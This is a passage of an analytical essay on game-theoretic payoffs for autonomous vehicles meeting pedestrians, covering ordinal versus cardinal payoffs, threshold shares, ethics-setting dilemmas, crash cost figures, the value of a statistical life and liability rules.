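A list of payoffs also leaves out the difference between doing harm and allowing it, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. In their example, a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. Many people think diverting the train is wrong because it does harm, whereas leaving it alone allows harm. In the formal game the two options are symmetric, and the names of the actions are not part of the game. Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at each decision as the "passive" one. The crossing game also lacks this information, because Go and Stop are only names for two columns. For a moving car the passive action is presumably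 to keep moving, and people may well disagree about whether a car that fails to brake has done harm or allowed it. The letters *a* to *h* cannot represent that disagreement, so a designer who thinks it matters has to add the mark or list the two kinds of harm as separate outcomes.

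## Which conclusions need more than the order

Some conclusions follow from a designer's ranking of the outcomes alone, while others also depend on how far apart she places them. To tell which, she can replace one player's payoffs with other numbers in the same order and work out the result again. If the result changes, it needs more than the ranking. She can then go back to the original payoffs and apply an affine transformation, which changes only the zero and the unit. A result that stays the same under every affine transformation, but not under every order-preserving one, needs cardinal payoffs. If it changes even under an affine transformation, it depends on something that preferences over gambles don't determine, such as where zero lies or how one player's scale compares with another's.

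If replacing the payoffs with other numbers in the same order changes a conclusion even once, the conclusion depends on more than the order. Surviving one replacement doesn't prove that the order is enough, since the new numbers may have been too close to the old ones. It is best to try extreme numbers and then look for an argument that covers every set of numbers in that order. Only one player's payoffs should change at a time, because the pedestrian and each kind of vehicle have their own scales. A result that survives only when all the scales stretch together relies on comparing payoffs across players.

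Yoo and Slavkovik write that cardinal measures are essential for ethical decisions under uncertainty, especially when safety must be traded against efficiency. In the crossing game, cardinal measures are essential for the pedestrian, but most of the results they report don't require them for the vehicles.

### When the pedestrian knows which vehicle is coming

Suppose first that the pedestrian can tell what kind of vehicle is approaching. Driving on is dominant for an insider-first vehicle because *f* > *h* and *b* > *d*, which holds whether *f*, *b* and *d* are 3, 2 and 1 or 1000, −5 and −6. She then compares *e* with *a* and waits, so the only equilibrium is that she waits and the vehicle drives on.

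With an outsider-first vehicle (*f* > *d* = *h* > *b*), the game has two pure equilibria. In one, she goes and it stops, since switching would give her *g* instead of *c*, or give it *b* instead of *d*, and each would be worse off. In the other, she waits and it goes, since switching would give her *a* instead of *e*, or give it *h* instead of *f*. Each comparison is again between two payoffs of the same player. With a default vehicle, which can only stop, she goes because *c* is greater than *g*.

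In any strategic game, not just crossings, the pure equilibria depend only on how each player ranks her own payoffs, so any payoff function with the right order gives the same ones. Osborne defines a game with ordinal preferences by its players, the actions open to each, and each player's preferences over combinations of actions. Yoo defines a "strategic game with cardinal preferences" by the same three items, so only the name makes it cardinal. A cardinal definition would also have to include preferences over gambles, for example between a certain wait and a 90% chance of crossing safely.

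Yoo also draws one conclusion about size from the order, arguing that an outsider-first vehicle with *d* above *h* would cost little to introduce and bring great benefits, because its ranking would differ from the default vehicle's by a single inequality. But two payoffs ranked by an inequality can differ by any amount, so the number of places in which two rankings differ does not measure the cost of replacing one vehicle with the other.

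### What the values of yielding contribute

When both kinds of vehicle are on the road, each has a payoff of −0.1 for a possible collision, but the payoff for yielding is *d* = 0 for the outsider-first vehicle and *d′* = −0.2 for the insider-first one. Yoo and Slavkovik take this difference to show that the outsider-first vehicle has a stronger commitment to people outside, because only the insider-first vehicle is penalized for yielding.

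Each vehicle knows its own type, and its best reply depends on what the pedestrian does. If she steps out, the outsider-first vehicle gets 0 from stopping and −0.1 from going, so it stops. The insider-first vehicle gets −0.2 from stopping and −0.1 from going, so it goes. These replies depend only on *d* being greater than *b* and *d′* being less than *b*, so they would stay the same if the −0.2 were −0.11 or −200, or if the 0 were −0.09.

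Comparing *d* with *d′* directly also fails the second half of the test, because the two vehicles' payoffs have no common scale. Adding 1 to all the insider-first vehicle's payoffs raises its payoff for yielding to 0.8, which is higher than the outsider-first vehicle's, and the penalty disappears.

A better way to compare their commitments is to ask what risk each vehicle would take to avoid yielding. If a clear road is worth 1 to both, the outsider-first vehicle drives on until the pedestrian is more than 91% likely to step out, as worked out earlier, and the insider-first vehicle drives on however likely she is to step out. These statements stay true under an affine transformation of either vehicle's payoffs, so they do show a difference in priorities.

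### The threshold share

Now suppose the pedestrian cannot tell the two kinds of vehicle apart, but knows that a share *p* of them are outsider-first. Her uncertainty turns stepping out into a gamble. If outsider-first vehicles stop for her and insider-first vehicles do not, she gets *c* with probability *p* and *a* with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected payoff is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(*c* − *a*).

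Waiting gives her *e* whatever comes, because *e* = *g*. Stepping out is at least as good as waiting when *a* + *p*(*c* − *a*) ≥ *e*. Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by *c* − *a*, which is positive, gives the threshold share, *t*:

*p* ≥ *t* = (*e* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

Yoo and Slavkovik reach the same formula, although one sentence in their derivation swaps *a* and *c*, giving her *a* from the outsider-first vehicle and *c* from the insider-first one.

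The threshold share is also the pedestrian's standard-gamble value for waiting, with crossing in front of a yielding vehicle as her best outcome and a possible collision as her worst. In the crossing game, crossing is the gamble, and the share of outsider-first vehicles is her probability of getting the best outcome.

An affine transformation, which replaces every payoff *u* with *ku* + *m*, does not change the threshold, because *m* cancels in both differences and *k* cancels in the ratio. Other order-preserving transformations can move the threshold almost anywhere. In the table, the payoffs for waiting and a safe crossing stay at 0 and 1, and only the collision payoff changes.

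| Possible collision (*a*) | Waiting (*e*) | Safe crossing (*c*) | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.091 |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | 0.909 |
| −1000 | 0 | 1 | 0.999 |

The order of the payoffs is the same in all three rows. In the first row, a pedestrian would step out if one vehicle in eleven were outsider-first. In the last, she would step out only if all but one in a thousand were.

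Some facts about the threshold *t* do follow from the order. Since *c* > *e* > *a*, both differences in the formula are positive and the numerator is the smaller, so *t* is strictly between 0 and 1 for any numbers in that order. The order also determines which way *t* moves when one of the payoffs changes. It rises if the possible collision becomes worse or waiting becomes more pleasant, and falls if crossing becomes more pleasant. A city could predict from the ranking alone that benches and shade at the kerb would make people demand better odds before stepping out, but not whether they would demand 10% or 99.9%.

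After deriving the formula, Yoo makes a stronger claim in the dissertation, that the pedestrian's preference (*c* > *e* > *a*, with a negative payoff for a collision) is a "sufficient condition to estimate" the threshold. It isn't sufficient, because payoffs that meet this condition can produce any threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if *a* is −1, *c* is 0 and *e* is −0.63, the threshold is 0.37, and varying *e* between −1 and 0 produces every other value in the range. The preference condition therefore guarantees that a threshold exists but gives no estimate of it.

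The assumption that *a* is negative is also unnecessary here. Yoo and Slavkovik list it among the reasons why the threshold lies between 0 and 1, but payoffs of 990, 1000 and 1001 for a collision, waiting and crossing give the same threshold, 10/11, as −10, 0 and 1. The sign would matter if zero had a meaning of its own, such as no loss to anyone, but that is part of the question of how to value a collision.

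Calculating the threshold requires one good measurement of how bad a collision is relative to the difference in payoff between waiting and crossing. If waiting delays a pedestrian by one second, the three-second collision penalty that Soni and Fox estimated in their experiment gives a threshold of 2/3. A penalty of a million seconds, closer to what they would have expected for a real crash, gives 0.999999.

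### Equilibria that involve chance

Yoo and Slavkovik look only for pure equilibria. The game also has mixed equilibria, in which some players choose their action at random, and these always depend on the size of the payoffs. A mixed equilibrium can also describe a large population in which a certain share of pedestrians step out and a certain share of vehicles stop, without any individual choosing at random.

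Take a street where every vehicle is outsider-first. For pedestrians to be indifferent between going and waiting, the chance that a vehicle stops has to give stepping out an expected payoff of exactly *e*. That chance is *t* again. For the vehicles to be indifferent, the share *x* of pedestrians who step out has to satisfy *xb* + (1 − *x*)*f* = *d*, which gives

*x* = (*f* − *d*) / (*f* − *b*).

This is the vehicle's break-even chance from the first section.

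In this mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If collisions become worse for pedestrians, they step out exactly as often as before, and vehicles stop more often. This is because pedestrians must remain indifferent between stepping out and waiting, and only a change in how often vehicles stop can keep them indifferent.

When both kinds of vehicle are present and *p* is above *t*, the insider-first vehicles always go, so only the outsider-first vehicles stop, each with probability *t*/*p*. If *p* is below *t*, stepping out would not be worth the risk even if every outsider-first vehicle stopped, so no mixed equilibrium exists.

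| Vehicles on the road | Equilibria | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Default only | She goes, it stops | Order |
| Insider-first only | She waits, it goes | Order |
| Outsider-first only | She goes, it stops | Order |
| | She waits, it goes | Order |
| | She goes with chance (*f* − *d*)/(*f* − *b*), it stops with chance *t* | Size |
| Both kinds, *p* below *t* | She waits, all vehicles go | Order, but size to show that there is no other |
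| Both kinds, *p* above *t* | She waits, all vehicles go | Order |
| | She goes, outsider-first vehicles stop, insider-first vehicles go | Size, to show that *p* is above *t* |
| | She goes with chance (*f* − *d*)/(*f* − *b*), outsider-first vehicles stop with chance *t*/*p*, insider-first vehicles go | Size |

(If *p* is exactly *t*, she is indifferent as long as the outsider-first vehicles stop. Any chance of going from (*f* − *d*)/(*f* − *b*) up to 1 then gives an equilibrium, alongside the one in which she waits and all vehicles go.)

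A city probably wouldn't settle into the mixed equilibria, since a small disturbance would lead away from them. If slightly more pedestrians than *x* step out, outsider-first vehicles do better by always stopping, which encourages still more pedestrians to step out. If slightly fewer do, the vehicles stop yielding and pedestrians give up trying to cross. The mixed equilibria matter mainly as tipping points between these two customs. Yoo and Slavkovik reasonably say that local expectations, infrastructure and culture may determine which custom prevails, but the payoffs determine how hard it is to switch between them. With *f*, *d* and *b* at 1, 0 and −0.1, outsider-first vehicles would keep driving past until about 91% of pedestrians stepped out in front of them. With *b* at −20, about 5% would be enough to make them yield.

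### How often both of them go

Yoo and Slavkovik recommend that policymakers keep the share of outsider-first vehicles close to 1 but below it. They think a share of 1 would invite pedestrians to take over the street, and that keeping some insider-first vehicles has a useful deterrent effect. They also recommend lowering the threshold, so that a city needs fewer outsider-first vehicles.

In the equilibrium they want, the pedestrian goes, outsider-first vehicles stop and insider-first vehicles go. Yoo describes this as traffic flowing well for everybody. But the pedestrian can't tell which type of vehicle is coming, so she also steps out in front of insider-first vehicles, which don't stop. The pedestrian and the vehicle therefore both go in a share 1 − *p* of encounters. At *p* = 0.95, that means 50 possible collisions per thousand encounters, and it is hard to see how a policymaker could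 call that smooth. Once the equilibrium is given, calculating this figure requires no payoffs.

The insider-first vehicles also deter no one in this equilibrium, because every pedestrian steps out. They deter people only when *p* is below *t*, and then everybody waits for every vehicle. The pedestrians in the model all have the same payoffs, so no share of insider-first vehicles could discourage the reckless and still let the careful cross. If their payoffs differed, a given share could deter some pedestrians and not others, but predicting which ones would require knowing how the sizes of their payoffs vary.

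The advice to stay "close to 1" can therefore lead to opposite results. Suppose two cities both reach *p* = 0.99 and rank the outcomes in the same order, but assign different payoffs to a collision. If the payoff is −10, the threshold is 0.909, and an equilibrium exists in which pedestrians step out and the pedestrian and vehicle both go in 1% of encounters. If the payoff is −1000, the threshold is 0.999, and the only equilibrium is that pedestrians always wait, even though 99% of vehicles would have stopped for them.

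Raising *p* all the way to 1 looks better within the model. The same two pure customs remain possible, and in the one where pedestrians go, no vehicle drives at them. Yoo calls the game between a pedestrian and a known outsider-first vehicle the best scenario in mixed traffic. The fear that pedestrians will take over comes from the case of the default vehicle, which can only stop.

Lowering the threshold raises a similar problem. Suppose better street design halves the loss from a collision, changing *a* from −10 to −5, so that *t* falls from 0.909 to 0.833. If the city then lets the share of outsider-first vehicles fall to the new threshold, the share of encounters in which both the vehicle and the pedestrian go rises from 9% to 17%, making collisions nearly twice as common, though half as bad. At the threshold, stepping out always has the same expected payoff as waiting, so the pedestrian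 gains nothing from the safer street. Yoo and Slavkovik call the threshold an optimal proportion, but it marks only the point at which the expected loss from stepping out equals the expected gain.

They also seem to treat the threshold sometimes as a minimum and sometimes as a maximum. They say that if collisions get worse, a city needs more outsider-first vehicles to deter pedestrians from taking risks. But adding such vehicles makes stepping out safer, so it can only encourage people to do it. The order of the payoffs shows which way the threshold moves, but a policymaker still has to decide which side of it traffic should be on.

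Yoo defends the preferred equilibrium as Pareto efficient, which means that no alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and treats the equilibrium in which pedestrians wait for everything as inefficient. The order of the payoffs is enough to show that the second claim is mistaken. When all vehicles go and the pedestrian waits, both kinds of vehicle get *f*, their highest payoff, which they can get in no other way. Any change in what the players do would leave at least one vehicle worse off or leave all payoffs as they were. The outcome is therefore Pareto efficient, though it may be unfair to pedestrians.

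As for the preferred equilibrium, if *p* is exactly at the threshold, the pedestrian would be just as happy waiting, and both kinds of vehicle would be better off if she did. So the equilibrium is inefficient there. Above the threshold, no other combination of fixed actions improves on it for everybody, but a traffic light might. Take *p* = 0.95 and payoffs of −10, 0 and 1 for the pedestrian, and let a clear road be worth 1 to each vehicle. Compare a light that lets her cross in nine encounters out of ten, while all vehicles stop, and holds her back in the tenth:

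| Player | Preferred equilibrium | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Outsider-first vehicle | 0 | 0.1 |
| Insider-first vehicle | −0.1 | −0.08 |

All three do better with the light, which Yoo and Slavkovik expect even the insider-first vehicle to obey. For that vehicle, the result depends on the size of *d′*, its payoff for yielding. If *d′* were −2 instead of −0.2, the vehicle's expected payoff with the light would be −1.7, and it would prefer the equilibrium. Its best replies in the original game would be the same with either number.

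### A prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings

A second argument to test comes from the debate over whether owners should choose how their cars behave when somebody has to be hurt (a personal ethics setting) or the state should impose one rule on all cars (a mandatory ethics setting). Gogoll and Müller argued for the mandatory setting in 2017. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they think that people who start out willing to be sacrificed for a greater number will notice selfish owners taking advantage of them and switch to selfish settings too. Everyone will then be more likely to die in traffic than if all had kept the moral setting. Since no owner can prevent this alone, they conclude that the government should require cars to minimise harm to all the people affected.

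The game they have in mind is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two owners, each ranks the possible combinations of settings as follows:

mine selfish, yours moral > both moral > both selfish > mine moral, yours selfish.

The selfish setting is better for each owner whatever the other does, so it is dominant. Both owners choose it and get their third-best outcome when they could have had their second-best. This conclusion depends only on the order in which each owner ranks the outcomes. Osborne gives the example of two firms that each charge a high or a low price. Each firm's possible profits are $1200, $1000, $600 and −$200, but he treats this as the same game as one with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because each firm ranks the four outcomes the same way in both games. An opponent of the mandatory setting therefore can't object to this conclusion on the grounds that the gain from selfishness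 is small.

A reader can object to the order of the payoffs. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves, and research finding that people approve of cars that minimise casualties but have an incentive to ride in cars that protect their own passengers. Krügel, however, surveyed a representative sample in Germany about driving manoeuvres that distribute risk, as ordinary traffic does. Participants were willing to take on risk themselves to benefit other road users. The conflict between private and common interest may therefore be milder when people think about added risk than when they think about certain death.

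Enough concern for others can remove the dilemma. In one of Osborne's exercises, each player cares about her own money plus a fraction α of the other player's. With the amounts 3, 2, 1 and 0, acting selfishly against a cooperative partner is worth 3, and mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 2α, so cooperation is the better reply when α is above 1/2. The same holds against a selfish partner, since 3α is then more than 1 + α. The dilemma therefore exists only when α is below 1/2. The game's solution depends only on the order of the final payoffs, but that order depends on the amounts of money used to calculate them. With other amounts, the critical value of α could be different. A designer who builds payoffs by adding weighted components therefore needs the sizes of those components, even if she later uses only the ranking.

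The claim that everyone's risk would fall under a mandatory setting is separate from the dominance argument. It concerns probabilities of death, so transforming the payoffs cannot show whether it is true. That depends on who travels with whom. Suppose a dilemma always involves a car with one occupant and a minibus with four, and each vehicle is equally likely to be the one that decides who dies. Under selfish settings, the lone occupant dies half the time and the four passengers die the other half, so an average of 2.5 people die. A rule that minimises deaths would always sacrifice the lone occupant. The average would fall to 1 and the passengers' risk would fall from 1/2 to 0, but the lone occupant's risk would rise from 1/2 to 1.

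If the five people swapped seats at random before each trip, everyone's risk would fall from 1/2 to 1/5 per dilemma, and the argument would hold for all of them. Someone who always drives alone gets no such benefit. If she cares only about surviving, she ranks a world of selfish settings above a world of moral ones, so for her the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Total deaths can fall without everyone's risk falling, so showing that a mandatory setting is in each person's own interest requires showing that it lowers everyone's risk.

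Even when a person's risk of death falls, whether she is better off can depend on the size of her payoffs. If a trip can end only in death or in arriving unharmed, a lower chance of death is better however far apart the two payoffs are. Their size can matter once serious injury is also possible. Suppose the mandatory setting reduces her chance of dying from 3 to 1 in a million trips but raises her chance of serious injury from 2 to 8 in a million. Her risk of injury rises by three times as much as her risk of death falls, so she is better off only if death is more than three times as bad as serious injury, with both measured from arriving unharmed. A positive affine transformation of the payoffs preserves that ratio, but another order-preserving change could alter it and reverse the conclusion.

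Bracanović rejects both settings and thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. Part of his case involves the same kind of weighing. He compares a mandatory setting to a "survival lottery", an imaginary scheme in which doctors kill randomly chosen people so that their organs can save several others. Knowing about such a scheme would cause widespread terror and distress, and he thinks that cars programmed to sacrifice people could have similar side effects. To decide whether slight fear among millions of road users outweighs the lives saved, a designer would need to know how large each is and how to compare one person's loss with another's. His other objections, that the state would be using some people merely as means and that it would take an ethical decision away from the individuals concerned, do not depend on how large the benefits are.

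## Pricing collisions, medical care and liability

Money is an obvious way to measure the size of a payoff. Repairs, hospital care and lost working time already have prices, and government economists have also put figures on pain and early death. Yoo moves toward this approach in a single remark, which includes "medical expenses, liability, and financial costs" for the pedestrian and the car manufacturer in the payoffs *a* and *b* and makes both negative. When payoffs are measured in money, the minus sign is meaningful, because zero can stand for nobody losing anything. But the items on the list overlap, since a medical bill is a financial cost and liability payments often cover it. The list also omits the possibility that the pedestrian dies or lives in pain for years, which most people would mention first.

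### What a crash costs, and who pays

The most detailed official figures for the United States come from Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They estimate that crashes in 2019 killed 36,500 people, injured about 4.5 million and used up $340 billion in care, repairs, lost work and other resources. With a value for lost quality of life added, the total comes to $1.37 trillion. These are the parts, with a rough guide to who bears each one first:

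| Component | Who bears it first |
|---|---|
| Medical care | The victim, insurers and public health programmes |
| Police, fire and ambulance services | Public services |
| Lost earnings and unpaid housework | The victim and her dependants |
| Disruption at work | Employers |
| Legal and court costs | Both sides, their insurers and the courts |
| Insurance administration | Policyholders, through premiums |
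| Property damage | Vehicle owners and their insurers |
| Congestion, extra fuel and pollution | Other road users and people nearby |
| Lost quality of life | The victim and her family |

Private insurers pay about 54% of the $340 billion, victims pay 23%, and governments pay 9%. Third parties, such as delayed motorists, pay most of the rest. These shares exclude lost quality of life because no insurer can take it over.

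In the crossing game, most of the resource cost of a collision falls on people who are not players. If *b* includes only what the manufacturer pays and *a* only what the pedestrian pays, the payoffs leave out the costs to taxpayers and to drivers delayed by the collision. A designer has to decide whether to count the costs to one party or to everyone.

Blincoe and colleagues also give the average cost per person, according to the person's worst injury. They use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which doctors grade injuries from minor to maximal. In 2019 dollars:

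| Worst injury | Medical care | Lost earnings and housework | Property damage | All economic costs | Lost quality of life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2,210 | 3,163 | 9,650 | 19,344 | 41,112 | 60,456 |
| Moderate | 13,269 | 32,086 | 9,616 | 71,419 | 402,341 | 473,760 |
| Serious | 69,345 | 131,717 | 17,835 | 280,726 | 1,763,881 | 2,044,607 |
| Severe | 188,626 | 346,385 | 20,565 | 675,727 | 2,938,008 | 3,613,735 |
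| Critical | 363,229 | 434,122 | 23,234 | 979,328 | 5,068,923 | 6,048,251 |
| Death | 17,289 | 1,378,118 | 15,185 | 1,606,644 | 9,651,851 | 11,258,495 |

The economic total also includes smaller items, such as legal costs and congestion. Individual cases can be three or more times these averages. The scale mostly reflects the threat to life soon after the crash, so a low-grade leg injury can still disable someone permanently.

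### Why medical cost is a bad proxy for harm

Medical care for someone who dies costs $17,289 on average, less than for a serious injury and about a twentieth of the cost for a critical one. This is probably because treatment stops when the patient dies, while a survivor with brain damage may need care for decades.

Suppose a designer used medical cost as her measure of harm, perhaps because hospitals keep good records of it. Her order of outcomes, from best to worst, would be:

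minor > moderate > death > serious > severe > critical.

A vehicle with these payoffs would choose a manoeuvre certain to kill a pedestrian over one certain to injure her seriously. If it added up costs across people, it would accept four deaths to prevent one serious injury, because four deaths at $17,289 each total $69,156, which is less than the figure for one serious injury. It would accept 21 deaths to prevent one critical injury. Changing the unit or zero point cannot fix this, because the payoffs rank the outcomes in the wrong order. Payoffs based on property damage have the same problem.

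Ranking outcomes by total economic cost makes death the worst outcome again, but mainly because death ends a person's earnings and housework. This reason is uncomfortable because a vehicle that estimated each person's lost earnings would take more care around a surgeon than around a pensioner.

Even when the costs rank injuries in the right order, the gaps between them also matter. Suppose one manoeuvre will certainly cause a pedestrian a minor injury, while another has a 1% chance of killing her and otherwise leaves her unhurt. Using economic costs alone, the expected cost is $19,344 for the first and $16,066 for the second, so the vehicle takes the 1% risk of killing her. With quality of life included, the figures are $60,456 and $112,585, so it chooses the minor injury, although both sets of costs rank the injuries in the same order.

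### The value of a statistical life

The quality-of-life figures are based on the value of a statistical life. The latest official figure, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Blincoe and colleagues used the 2019 figure, $10.9 million. The department adjusts the value each year for changes in prices and real incomes.

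If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one of them would be saved. The $14.2 million is the sum of what they would pay to avoid a small risk, not a price any of them has put on certain death. Economists infer such payments from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay and from the prices of safety products.

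According to Blincoe and colleagues, most researchers estimate the value at between $5 million and $15 million, but some studies have found more than $30 million. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that total harm from crashes in 2019 was between $869 billion and $1.76 trillion when they vary the official value by 40% in either direction, as the department advises.

A designer who borrows these figures can easily distort the ratios between them. If she takes the value of a death from the 2025 guidance and the value of a critical injury from the 2019 table, a death becomes 2.3 times as bad as a critical injury instead of 1.9 times. Converting every figure into euros would preserve the ratios, but updating only one changes them. Adding lost earnings to the full value of a statistical life is also a mistake, because people presumably already consider their future earnings when they pay for safety.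 Avoiding this double counting is probably why the quality-of-life figure for a death is about $1.2 million below the value of a statistical life for the same year.

### The gamble inside *b* > *d*

The insider-first vehicle's defining inequality, *b* > *d*, looks like a plain ranking of two outcomes. But *b* covers everything that may happen if both players go, from a near miss to a death, so it is the payoff of a gamble. Let *r* be the chance of a crash, *C* its cost to whoever the vehicle acts for, and *D* the cost of the delay from yielding. With a clear road at zero, *b* is −*rC* and *d* is −*D*, so

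*b* > *d* exactly when *rC* < *D*.

The designer therefore can't write down this order until she has multiplied a probability by a cost.

Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.001, a crash would do $500 of damage to the vehicle, and a delay costs $0.60. If each passenger's time is valued at an illustrative $20 an hour, the delay is a little under two minutes for one passenger, or 27 seconds for four. The company that runs the vehicle bears all these costs and counts no others.

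| Liability if there is a crash | Expected cost of going | Cost of yielding | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.001 × $500 = $0.50 | $0.60 | *b* > *d* |
| $100,000 | 0.001 × $100,500 = $100.50 | $0.60 | *d* > *b* |

The vehicle is insider-first in the first row and outsider-first in the second, although the car, the street and the designers' moral views are the same in both. Any liability above $100 switches the label, so a vehicle that a company sells as considerate may put outsiders first only because it operates where injured pedestrians can sue.

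Yoo's pedestrian crosses illegally, so liability for hitting her could depend on which of two traditional US rules applies. Contributory negligence bars negligent victims from recovering anything, so the vehicle would drive on if she were found negligent. Comparative negligence reduces her damages by her share of the fault, which would have to exceed 99.9% before liability fell below $100. The same software could therefore be insider-first in one state and outsider-first in another.

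The order also depends on *r*. Even with $100,000 of liability, *b* exceeds *d* when the chance of a crash is below about six in a million. If the company instead charged itself the full $11.3 million that Blincoe and colleagues assign to a death, the vehicle would still drive on at a crash risk of one in 20 million. Almost everyone accepts risks of that size in ordinary traffic, so *b* > *d* is not objectionable in itself. A considerate vehicle differs from an inconsiderate one in how small the risk must be before it drives on.

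Yoo and Slavkovik's payoffs look strange when converted to dollars. Their insider-first vehicle gets −0.2 for yielding and −0.1 for a possible collision. If zero means no loss and yielding costs $0.60, the possible collision has an expected cost of $0.30. At a crash probability of 0.001, the crash itself would cost $300, but the average economic cost of a damaged vehicle in a crash that injures nobody is $5,251. For the crash to cost as much as even a minor injury, $60,456, its probability would have to be about one in 200,000.

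### Liability moves a cost

Liability changes what a company pays but not how badly the pedestrian is hurt. Suppose she needs $69,345 of medical care, the average for a serious injury, and that this is the only cost counted.

| | No liability | Company pays damages | Both sums entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's loss | $69,345 | $0 | $69,345 |
| Company's loss | $0 | $69,345 | $69,345 |
| Total | $69,345 | $69,345 | $138,690 |

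The last column shows the double count that results when a designer enters the medical bill as the pedestrian's cost and the damages as the company's cost, but forgets that the damages pay the bill. If she also enters the company's insurance premium, she may count part of the same injury a third time.

Blincoe and colleagues avoid this in their table, which has no line for damages. The table does include legal costs and insurance administration, which average $27,714 and $28,698 for a serious injury. These belong in the total because moving money between parties takes up time that lawyers and claims handlers could have spent on something else.

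Whether a payoff should include liability depends on its purpose. Someone predicting how a company will program its vehicles should include what the company expects to pay. Someone comparing two designs by their total cost to everyone should count each injury once and leave out payments between the parties. If the payoff is meant to represent moral priorities, it is better to enter the pedestrian's injury directly. Liability can substitute for the injury if no better figure is available, but the injury itself must then be left out.

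Counting an injury twice errs on the side of caution when the vehicle is weighing that injury against a delay. When the vehicle has to divide risk between people, however, the double count can create a priority that nobody chose. If pedestrians can sue the company and passengers have waived that right, a pedestrian's injury is counted twice and a passenger's once. The vehicle would then give pedestrians about twice the weight of passengers because of an accounting error.

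### How a lawmaker might set liability

Lawmakers can also use liability to influence behaviour. In *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Di, Chen and Talley (2019) ask which rule for sharing crash losses would lead to the lowest total cost to society. In their model, a lawmaker first chooses the rule. A manufacturer then chooses how careful its vehicles will be, which in the model means how good their sensors are. Finally, each human driver decides how carefully to drive. Those who move earlier anticipate how the others will respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. When two human drivers meet, they choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

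More care by either party makes a crash less likely and less severe. The expected loss from an encounter is the probability of a crash times its severity. This is the product *rC* above, except that the players' choices now determine both factors. The mix of encounters depends on the share of vehicles that are autonomous. If 30% are, then 49% of encounters are between two human drivers, 42% are mixed and 9% are between two autonomous vehicles.

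Di and colleagues study a form of comparative negligence, in which a party's share of the loss depends on how far its care falls short of a legal standard. They point out that under one earlier version of the formula, if two parties crash even though both exceeded the standard, the more careful one pays the larger share. They propose a new formula to deal with such cases.

They show that the game has exactly one equilibrium and then simulate it. Their main finding is that human drivers could develop moral hazard, driving less carefully because the road seems safer. They also conclude that a well-designed liability rule is crucial for society to benefit from the technology.

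A small example with invented numbers shows how both results can arise. Suppose a crash costs $100,000, and a driver can cut its probability from 0.0002 to 0.0001 by staying attentive, which takes effort worth $4 per encounter. This saves $10 in expected losses, so it is worthwhile for society, but it is worthwhile for the driver only if he bears at least 40% of the loss. Now suppose better autonomous vehicles halve both probabilities. Staying attentive then saves $5, which is still more than the effort is worth, but a driver who bears 40% of the loss gains only $2 and stops being attentive. The lawmaker has to raise his share to 80% to keep him careful.

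These findings come from a simulation of drivers with certain costs, and real drivers may respond differently. The model also contains no pedestrians. Even so, it shows why liability is a poor measure of harm. In the example, the manufacturer's share of the loss falls from 60% to 20% when the lawmaker changes the rule. A vehicle that measured harm by its maker's liability would then treat the same crash as a third as bad, although the victim's injuries would be just as severe.

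Di and colleagues also mention the legal scholar Steven Shavell's proposal for what amounts to a tax on accidents, in a future where all vehicles are autonomous. Manufacturers would pay the state, which would give them a reason to take care, but unlike damages, the payment wouldn't cover the victim's bills. The victim would bear her loss and the manufacturer would bear the payment, so the total loss would have to include both, minus what the state receives.

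### What a pedestrian would tolerate in dollars

Money also gives the threshold share a definite value. By the formula derived earlier, the share of insider-first vehicles that a pedestrian will tolerate is

1 − *t* = (*c* − *e*) / (*c* − *a*),

which is the cost of waiting divided by the cost of a collision, with both measured from a safe crossing. Suppose she waits ten seconds and her time is worth $20 an hour. Waiting then costs her about $0.056. If a collision costs her $1 million, she will tolerate 0.056 in a million, or about one insider-first vehicle in 18 million.

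This makes it very hard to follow Yoo and Slavkovik's advice to keep the share of outsider-first vehicles close to but below 1. In a city with a million vehicles, one insider-first vehicle would be enough to keep every pedestrian at the kerb, provided each pedestrian was as likely to meet that vehicle as any other.

The answer changes with the meaning of *a*. The calculation assumes that an insider-first vehicle is certain to hit her if she steps out. If the chance is only one in a thousand, because she can jump back or the vehicle swerves, *a* is −$1,000 and she will tolerate about one insider-first vehicle in 18,000. The severity of the injury matters too:

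| Cost of a certain collision | Insider-first vehicles she will tolerate |
|---|---|
| $60,456 (minor injury) | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| $1 million | About 1 in 18 million |
| $14.2 million (value of a statistical life) | About 1 in 254 million |

All of these thresholds are so close to 1 that they would look identical on a graph of the model's results. But their effects on a street would be very different, because the tolerable number of insider-first vehicles in the last row is less than 1/200 of the number in the first.

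### From predicted injuries to a single cost

A vehicle on the road would have to estimate the injuries before it could price them. *Autonomous Vehicle Cost-Prediction-Based Decision-Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions Using Ethical Foundations* (Wu, 2020), a master's thesis at McMaster University in Canada, describes a way to do both for a vehicle that is about to crash and has several possible manoeuvres. Statistical models use facts such as the type of collision, the road surface, and each person's age and seat to predict that person's chances of no injury, injury and death. Wu trained the models on Canadian police records covering about 1.3 million people from 1999 to 2016, and tested them on records from 2017.

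Less than 1% of the people in the records died, so a model that never predicted a death would be right about deaths over 99% of the time but useless. Wu therefore also checks recall, the share of actual deaths that a model predicts, and tries giving rare outcomes more weight in training. The extra weight can help a model catch deaths, but it also tends to inflate their predicted probability, so an expected cost based on that probability may be too high unless someone corrects the probability first.

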